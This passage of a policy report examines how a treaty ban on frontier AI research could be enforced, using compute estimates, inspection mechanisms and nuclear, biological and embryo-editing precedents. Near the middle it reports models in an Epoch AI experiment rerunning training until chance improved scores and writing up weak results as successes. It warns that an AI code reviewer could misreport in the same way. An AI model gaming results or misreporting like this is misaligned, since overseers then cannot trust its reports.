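| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces for a model to read | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Does part of the transformer's work faster | 6 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training over many chips | Negligible | 51 |

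The transformer may be the most important of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, and one H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original paper in about 11 hours. ZeRO needed many chips but hardly any computation, because its inventors only had to run it briefly to see that it worked. Nine of the innovations needed so little computation that a limit on total computation would not catch them, though a limit on cluster size could catch some.

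These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the true totals were higher. They also leave out post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress, and any methods that companies kept secret. Researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully, though, and some could probably still have made the same discoveries.

Research is also using more computation. Excluding innovations that needed very little, the median computation behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty prohibits a training run, and the typical hardware would reach about 1,000 H100s. This would make research much easier to detect. But the trend comes from years when leading labs had plenty of chips, and Barnett expects strict limits to push people towards methods that need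 less computing. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically and that governments would also need laws against the research itself.

### Proving that a method works at scale

A researcher with only eight chips may not be able to tell whether an idea is good. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites reports from people in the industry that many methods do well in small experiments but disappoint in large models. A secret laboratory that can run only small experiments might therefore collect many promising methods without being able to tell which ones would work in large models.

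There is some experimental evidence that scale matters. An earlier study estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated the source of that gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. The tested innovations saved less than a factor of ten in total. The paper estimates that untested ones would save less than another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained for small models.

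Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help large models more than small ones. At the scale of 2023 models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. About 1,300-fold of it came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer and finding a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations and could be well off.

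If the result is roughly right, the treaty would be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the necessary computation falls threefold each year, a figure they took from the same earlier study, so they may have overestimated how quickly small clusters become dangerous. Inventing the transformer took few resources, but most of its benefit came in large models. Anyone who secretly discovered the next transformer would still need a large training run to benefit much from it, and inspectors would check the code of any such run for unfamiliar methods.

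That protection might weaken under a ban. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones. Researchers with a few hidden chips would look for methods suited to small models. Discoveries made on small clusters can also carry over to large models. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, with a version of Muon, a training method first tested on small models.

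### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher sorts 28 mechanisms that could help enforce a research ban into four groups, and ranks the mechanisms within each group by a rough judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. Five of the 28, including education for researchers, discourage or prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Number | Ranked first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | A small, loyal team may have none |
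| Declared organisations | 12 | AI that reviews research code | Inspectors must know that it sees all the code and does the job well |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Misses hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous AI and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Nobody can reliably measure the limits of a model's abilities |

Whistleblowers are the most promising source of evidence about secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. Intelligence agencies could look for suspicious hiring or chip rentals, although a secret AI project leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons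 programme.

Investigators could also interview researchers and search offices with a warrant from an international judge. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice, but no country has used that right. Lie detectors are a weaker option because scientists haven't established that polygraph tests work for screening, though the CIA requires its staff to take them. Scher would use the results only as a reason to investigate further.

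Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring, though they could keep selling access to existing models. To protect trade secrets, an AI reviewer could check their code and experiment records and report only possible violations to inspectors. Inspectors could also work in the companies' offices full time, as they do at American nuclear plants, or oversee monitoring software on employees' computers. A cheaper method is to have several employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research is going on, as American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts. This wouldn't stop a determined company, but more people would be personally responsible if the statements were lies.

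Companies could register research plans in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. This would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make excuses harder, because a company caught doing banned research would have to show that the authorities had approved it or admit that it had avoided registration. But reviewers can't always predict what research will lead to. U-Net, for example, was designed to segment biomedical images and was later used in image generators.

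The checks on monitored chips build on the treaty's other controls. Besides reviewing training code, inspectors could look for patterns of chip use that suggest experiments, much as cloud companies already look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. They could also try to make chips run only approved models. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

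The last group of measures is meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. A treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data, to prevent anyone from developing an AI that can do AI research. That limit could also make new models worse at the ordinary programming that many businesses want. Governments could require better security for the most capable models, but companies would struggle to keep out another government's spies.

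Scher thinks all these methods are weakest against secret data centres. A government that broke the treaty could protect its own project from the police and discourage witnesses, while a company or a rogue academic would also have to hide from the authorities.

A ban could greatly reduce frontier AI research without catching everyone who breaks it, because most researchers want legal jobs and investors don't want to fund a crime. Scher guesses that effort on this research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls this figure speculative.

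If a ban cut research effort by 90%, progress might slow by less than 90%, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. At the historical rate, the computation needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold in about four years. With 10% of the effort, this would take about 42 years if progress were proportional to effort, or about 13 years if it were proportional to the square root of effort.

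### When AI does the research

The estimate of 1–10% assumes that people do most of the research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of leading AI companies at around 5,000, and perhaps only a few hundred of them are essential. Governments could track that many people. But if AI systems could do the research themselves, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

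AI models can't yet do all of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new post-training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older ideas. Fable 5 didn't produce a useful improvement. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better, but still fell short of it.

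*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies in which agents tried to reproduce scientists' unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the scientists rejected the results. So for now, a secret project would need some very good human researchers, any of whom might report it.

However, AI already seems to make those researchers much faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", while the company says only that it may do so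 soon. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result, because AI can save researchers a lot of time on programming and experiments even if people still have to come up with the ideas.

When AI makes researchers faster, a secret project needs fewer people and is harder to catch. Suppose each person on the project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If AI lets ten people do the same work, the chance drops to 18%.

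The chips would also be hard to find. Each model in Epoch AI's experiment had 3,000 chip-hours, which sixteen chips could supply in about eight days, though the project would need more chips to run the AI researcher itself. If existing models become good enough to do research alone, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for. AI companies could fairly easily add AI research to the misuse they already scan for, but they would find it much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that they were scanning everything.

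AI could also help the inspectors. Software can read far more code than a team of auditors, and people object less to constant surveillance of an AI than of a scientist. But inspectors would have to be careful about trusting an AI reviewer. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made weak results look like successes. A reviewer that misreported its findings in the same way could clear a project that should have been stopped.

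Even when a company lets outsiders in, other countries may learn little from the visit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors' work. But under the treaty, some of the inspectors would work for the Chinese government, and China would have little reason to believe an auditor who said an American company was complying but couldn't show the evidence.

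Some researchers would begin with a limit that is easier to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their chips and that independent auditors verify the reports. Companies would then move most of their computing from research on new capabilities to safety research and serving customers. In a post about the plan, Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on the share used for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to agree on stronger measures.

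Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, the auditors could keep their error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to slow a company down, but far too much error to enforce a complete ban. In a company with 500,000 H100s, 6% would be 30,000 chips, and half of the innovations in Barnett's sample needed fewer than eight. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research needs such accounts anyway, because otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

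Governments could also restrict which AI systems may do research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers letting companies use only models above a certain age for AI research, or freezing the ability of the models they use. elifland and romeo slightly prefer a compute cap but would ideally combine it with a freeze, since a cap slows research immediately and a freeze has more effect in the long run. A freeze would directly address the problem of AI improving its successors, while letting people continue their own research.

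### Surveillance and academic freedom

A research ban would intrude on people's lives far more than a limit on chips. Governments could question scientists about their work, follow their careers and monitor their computers. Scher's list includes secure offices where researchers can't bring their own phones. Since the treaty also covers teaching and publishing, a professor might have to drop part of a machine-learning course.

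The number of interviews needed depends on how many people count as high-risk. Interviewing each of the 5,000 staff at leading companies once a year would take about 20 interviews every working day. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Interviewing all of them once a year would take 280 interviews every working day, though most have never worked on a frontier model.

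In the United States, the ban would also face a constitutional challenge. The closest precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment it is created, even by someone outside the government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government can still regulate protected speech for a strong enough reason, but it would have to persuade judges that publishing a faster training method is dangerous enough to justify regulation.

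The vague boundary makes this worse. The research division could change the definition of restricted research, and in an emergency the Director-General, who heads the whole technical body, could change it immediately for up to thirty days. A scientist might therefore start a legal project and find a month later that it had become a crime. Universities would probably avoid research near the boundary, so some useful narrow AI would not be developed even though the treaty encourages it. The division would answer researchers' questions about what is allowed, which would help if it did so quickly and published its answers.

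Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty could be abused. They point out that governments already carry out extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research, and argue that narrow powers, international control and openness about how officials use those powers would reduce the danger. Existing surveillance is a weak defence, since many people think there is too much already. Their better argument is that without research limits, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which would affect far more people than questioning a few thousand specialists.

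Scher also warns that governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, so they are a good place to start. Governments could also pay people to leave the field. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries set up a centre to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Doing the same for AI researchers would be expensive, given what leading companies pay them, but it would need much less surveillance than watching thousands of unemployed experts who know how to build the banned technology.

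## Earlier partial bans: uranium enrichment, embryo editing and biological weapons

The Soviet Union promised in 1972 not to make biological weapons, but some of its scientists spent years making them. Other governments later paid some of these scientists to take up peaceful work. The 1972 treaty forbids one use of biology and leaves the rest legal. Governments have also banned some uses of uranium enrichment and human embryo editing while allowing others. People have broken all three bans, but for different reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to AI.

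### Fuel and bombs on one scale

In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the others are uranium-238. Enrichment removes uranium-238, usually in centrifuges that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift outward. Most power reactors use fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90%.

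The percentages make reactor fuel look much further from a bomb than it is. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, including 7 of uranium-235, and loses none of those 7. It has to remove about 845 of the others to reach 4.5%, but only about 150 more to reach 90%. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The table shows how much of the effort needed to reach 90% a plant has already done at each level, if its waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

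| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 0% |
| 4.5% | Power reactors | 76% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 92% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock in 2025 | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

A country with a legal fuel industry can therefore do most of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking any rule. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all but five members must not make nuclear weapons and must accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty doesn't set a maximum enrichment level.

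The inspectors mostly do accounting. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, put seals on containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal the enrichment levels reached there. They want to notice quickly if a country diverts highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly enough for one bomb. At first they checked little beyond what each country declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. Many countries have since given them wider access.

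The treaty costs its members little money, because they can run reactors and buy fuel abroad, but they do give up military power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections are only part of the reason the number stayed low. Many countries felt safe without a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them.

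### Argentina, Brazil and Iran

Argentina and Brazil were military rivals, and by the late 1980s both had enrichment plants that international inspectors couldn't visit. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine sites and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones, alongside the IAEA. Brazil still enriches uranium for its power stations, and neither country has built a bomb. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges, citing trade secrets. Brazil and the IAEA then agreed on a partial view that kept the machines hidden.

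The agreement between Argentina and Brazil is an encouraging precedent for the mutual inspections that Scher and colleagues want between the United States and China. But giving up the pursuit of nuclear weapons was much easier for Argentina and Brazil because they had mostly stopped wanting them. Both had replaced military governments with elected ones before they signed, and neither was close to having a weapon.

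Iran is the main case in which a partial ban failed. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, it could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms. Although the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran openly began to exceed the limits the following year, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched a little further.

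Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next morning, on the day inspectors planned to visit. As a result, the IAEA still didn't know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. More strikes hit nuclear sites in the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

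Iran says monitoring can't go ahead while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The inspectors had done their job until this dispute. The agreement failed because the United States stopped wanting it and Iran then had less reason to comply.

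The case also shows a risk in the draft AI treaty, which would allow strikes on data centres as a last resort. Bombing can destroy a plant, but it may also end the inspections that would reveal what survived. AI chips would be at least as easy to move and hide as centrifuges.

### Editing and cloning human embryos

Scientists use much the same tools to edit an embryo for a few days' study as to edit one that will become a child. Many countries therefore allow editing for research but forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In Britain, a licensed laboratory may edit an embryo and keep it for up to 14 days, but anyone who places an edited embryo in a woman can go to prison for up to ten years. An inspector can enforce these rules without deciding what the scientist intended, because they set a time limit and forbid one definite step.

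In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA, to disable a gene in embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born, and a court later revealed a third child. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. China had no specific criminal law against such births, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In 2020 China passed one with a maximum sentence of seven years.

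A journalist, not an inspector, found He Jiankui's trial in a public register, and He, who wanted the credit, announced the births himself. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and none had raised a public alarm. If he and the parents had also kept quiet, the children might have grown up unnoticed. The scientists' silence is a bad sign for a research ban that relies heavily on whistleblowers, although they had no reward or legal protection to encourage them to speak up.

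### The American funding rules

The United States Congress restricts embryo editing by controlling what federal agencies may spend, rather than by making it a crime. For about three decades it has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. A second rule, which Representative Robert Aderholt introduced in 2015, stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering clinical trials of embryos with heritable changes. Pink Sheet's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* reports that the agency can't even "acknowledge receipt" of an application.

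That wording matters because an American drug trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects. If the FDA never officially receives the application, the 30 days never start. Congress has to renew the rule every year. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House spending bill for 2027 includes it again.

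The rule on trials is simple and has worked so far, but it also blocks mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors use a donor's egg to avoid passing on faulty DNA from outside the cell's nucleus. Britain allowed this in 2015, with a licence for each case, and doctors there have since reported healthy births. Scientific American reported that people who wanted to drop the American rule argued that the FDA could review such requests as it does other new treatments. A ban on general-purpose AI could block useful medicine in the same way if no regulator could grant exceptions.

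The rule on research money has mainly changed who pays. In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported editing single-cell human embryos with a more precise tool than He Jiankui had used. The team started no pregnancies. Czech and Korean research bodies, an American foundation and the company Genomic Prediction paid for the work. Alexis Komor, a scientist in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had restrained American university laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli disagrees that the work opens the way to enhancement, and points out that the method was toxic. Embryos survived only one of the two ways of delivering the editing tool, and in most of the survivors the edits differed from cell to cell.

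A funding rule would do even less to stop AI research, because the leading companies fund their own. The Columbia work also shows that legal research under a partial ban can bring the forbidden use closer. Each improvement in precision does this, even if the scientists don't want that use.

### Companies and clones

Private companies are now working towards gene-edited children. Sharma's *This startup wants to edit embryos*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the San Francisco start-up Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and has considered doing research in places such as the United Arab Emirates. It also reports that the company has promised not to begin human trials until it has established that the procedure is safe.

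Origin Genomics, which launched in New York in March 2026, says it is "solely focused on research" and would offer mitochondrial replacement if new laws allowed it. Its founder, Cathy Tie, has pointed to state "right to try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal rules. This account comes from *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing.

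But much of the biotechnology industry supports a ban. Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that three organisations for cell and gene therapy called in 2025 for a ten-year global ban on heritable editing. Their members would lose little from one, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would add something medically important for only a few families. Preventive's $30 million would buy only about a thousand H100 AI chips. If the ban on edited babies has held mainly because few people would profit from breaking it, it is weak evidence about whether an AI ban would hold.

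Bans on human reproductive cloning have an even better record. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2017, and a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, but nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned baby. Governments never agreed on a UN treaty, though. France and Germany proposed one in 2001 that would ban only reproductive cloning, while the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning cloned embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a vague, non-binding declaration instead. The countries all opposed cloning babies but couldn't agree on how much research to forbid, and negotiations over an AI treaty could easily get stuck on the same question.

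### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. Its members may not develop, make or keep them in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. They may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. Since the definition doesn't depend on a list of germs, new discoveries can't make it out of date.

Purpose is hard to inspect, however, and the convention has no inspectors. The same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and workers can clean it within hours. Weighing the contents doesn't help much either, because a tiny sample can grow into a large stock in days. AI models pose the same problem, since anyone who steals the weights can make as many copies as they like.

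The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work alongside legitimate medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the anthrax had come from the military.

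Biopreparat had perhaps 30,000 employees at its peak. If it averaged only 10,000 over its first 15 years, that was 150,000 person-years of work before a senior scientist told the West about it. At that rate, a secret laboratory of 100 people would have one such defection every 1,500 years on average. The earlier example of a research ban used a far higher rate, a 2% chance per person each year. The Soviet rate is probably too low for AI, because many Biopreparat employees didn't know what their work was for and hardly any could travel freely. But the case suggests that a closed government can keep a very large program secret.

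The Biological Weapons Convention didn't require governments to give up much that they valued. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and generals doubted that germs would be reliable in battle. Soviet leaders disagreed about the weapons' value, and the convention couldn't stop them from continuing their program.

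In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and inspections of suspicious sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. The first objection was reasonable, because a laboratory can destroy evidence quickly. But even imperfect visits might have made a programme with dozens of sites and thousands of workers much harder to run.

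Negotiators are trying again to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group that met in August made progress toward creating a body to review new science, but members still disagreed about when countries may restrict exports of biological materials and technology. The group's agenda also includes compliance and verification. It had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027.

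### The chemical weapons comparison

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans chemicals by purpose, but it adds lists of specific chemicals, quantity thresholds and inspectors. The chemicals are sorted into three lists, called schedules, with stricter rules for those that have fewer peaceful uses.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
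| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Declare plants above 1 tonne a year; inspections above 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Declare plants above 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 tonnes |

The draft AI treaty would limit training compute in much the same way that the Chemical Weapons Convention limits chemicals. By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. American chemical companies had helped to design the convention's inspections and supported it, since they made almost no money from the weapons it banned. AI companies would be much less cooperative about a ban on general-purpose AI, which is their main product.

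The quantities make inspection possible but can't make it complete. The original schedules did not include Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Russia said in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons, and the following year attackers used Novichok in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility. Novichok was already illegal because the ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but the members didn't add it to the schedules until 2019. An AI law could similarly combine a compute threshold for routine checks with a broader prohibition that covers dangerous systems below the threshold.

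Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its government had used sarin again in 2017. Russia then ended their mandate with a Security Council veto. As in Iran, the inspectors learned a good deal, but powerful governments couldn't agree on how to respond.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

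The precedents differ from frontier AI in ways that matter for both detection and incentives.

| | Uranium enrichment | Embryo editing | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Special plants and a rare material | An ordinary fertility clinic | An ordinary laboratory | Thousands of chips, though better methods may need fewer |
| Who could break the ban | Governments | Many clinics | Governments and some small groups | A few companies and governments |
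| What a ban gives up | Mostly military power | A small market | Weapons of doubtful military value | Great commercial and military value |
| What reveals a breach | Inspectors and spies | A birth, if someone talks | Defectors or an outbreak | Perhaps nothing until someone uses the system |

AI's physical footprint is more like that of uranium enrichment than that of biology. Both an enrichment plant and an AI cluster can be small. Making one bomb's worth of uranium a year takes about 5,400 separative work units, and modern centrifuges use around 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, so the plant would draw about 31 kilowatts on average. Sixteen H100s, which fit in a cupboard, draw about 26 kilowatts with their cooling. Governments find such enrichment plants largely by tracking who buys the specialised parts and where the uranium goes. They could track chips in a similar way, although the world has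 over 20 million leading AI chips, nearly all in legal use.

Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for AI controls than for uranium controls. Centrifuges need about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older enrichment process, gaseous diffusion, which makes a plant much easier to hide. That change took roughly three decades. If the computation needed for a given AI ability falls threefold each year, a fiftyfold saving takes about three and a half years. The physics of a uranium bomb also stays the same, so the IAEA can keep its threshold at 25 kilograms, while an AI inspector's threshold would need constant revision.

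A ban is easier for now because there are few leading developers. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Nuclear negotiators had longer, and even then their success was mostly in persuading countries not to start. South Africa, which had six nuclear weapons, is the only country to have built its own and then given them up. The United States and China would have to abandon general-purpose AI research when they already lead in it.

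Several scholars think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the research institute Chatham House argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that nuclear safeguards depend on materials that inspectors can measure and trace, which AI lacks. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn stressed in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, whereas nuclear weapons have very few.

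Both objections are strong against any plan to control AI as a whole, but weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, because the chips for those runs are fairly scarce and easy to count. Horowitz and Kahn's point about civilian uses is harder to answer. A country can have all the nuclear electricity it wants without building a bomb, but a company has to train a general-purpose model to sell its full benefits. Russell made a related point about embryo editing in 2019.

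Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be wildly inconsistent with the care governments take over nuclear power. This is a good reason to want a ban, but the precedents suggest that governments must also believe in the danger. Nuclear negotiators had proof from Hiroshima of what they were trying to prevent, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

Governments also improved these regimes mostly after someone had broken the rules. The IAEA got wider access after inspectors found Iraq's secret programme, China wrote its criminal law after He Jiankui's experiment, and members of the chemical weapons treaty added Novichok to its lists after the Salisbury poisoning. Governments might not get a second chance after a violation of a superintelligence ban, so inspectors would need to find the weaknesses in advance. They could do this through the trial inspections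 that MIRI suggests before any binding limits. Governments could also pay teams to try to hide chips or forbidden research from the inspectors.

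## The AI investment boom and the cost of stopping

A ban on new general-purpose AI would interrupt one of the largest investment booms in peacetime American history, whereas companies gave up very little when governments banned chemical weapons and gene-edited babies. Estimates of what society would lose range from almost nothing to half of American output, mainly because economists disagree about what future models will do.

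### Spending and revenue

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but most of the growth comes from AI. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of American GDP a year.

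The leading labs earn much less than this. The table combines figures from *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss in the same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
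| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (sought in a funding round) | $1.4 trillion (on the stock market) |

OpenAI's loss includes pay in shares. Landymore (2026) gives a lower figure for the loss, just over $10.9 billion, in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. According to Dina, OpenAI expects revenue to triple from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic's annual run rate, which extends recent sales over a full year, reached $81 billion by November.

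Together the two labs earned $27 billion in the quarter, about an eighth of what the four big companies spent on capital projects. The comparison is rough because those companies also sell AI. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Even so, much of the spending is a bet on future sales, many of which a ban would put at risk.

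### The falls in AI shares

Investors had become less sure of that bet by late October. Chittum reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its value, or about $500 billion, on 29 October after disappointing results. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two days later the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, and the seven largest technology companies lost about $1 trillion, according to Mollman (2026) in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. The index rose 1.1% the next day. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed later that month and $1.4 trillion by early December, according to Dina.

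Several reports blame the November fall in tech stocks on fear of political limits. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links it to voters' rejection of data centres. Mollman counts 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and in all but one, voters supported some kind of restriction. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity companies expect to add in the United States in 2028.

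Politics was only one cause of the fall in AI shares. Chip shares had already fallen 20% before the election, as borrowing costs rose and investors questioned the returns on AI (Mawson, 2026, *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*). Reuters also reports that CoreWeave and Nebius, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips, had lost at least half their value since 6 October.

Still, the sell-off is evidence against the idea that too much money is at stake for governments to restrict AI. Investors who were confident of that would have had little reason to sell over an election result. But the voters were mostly objecting to electricity bills, water use and noise near their homes, and many people who want to limit data centres may have no opinion about superintelligence.

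### Acemoglu's estimate from tasks

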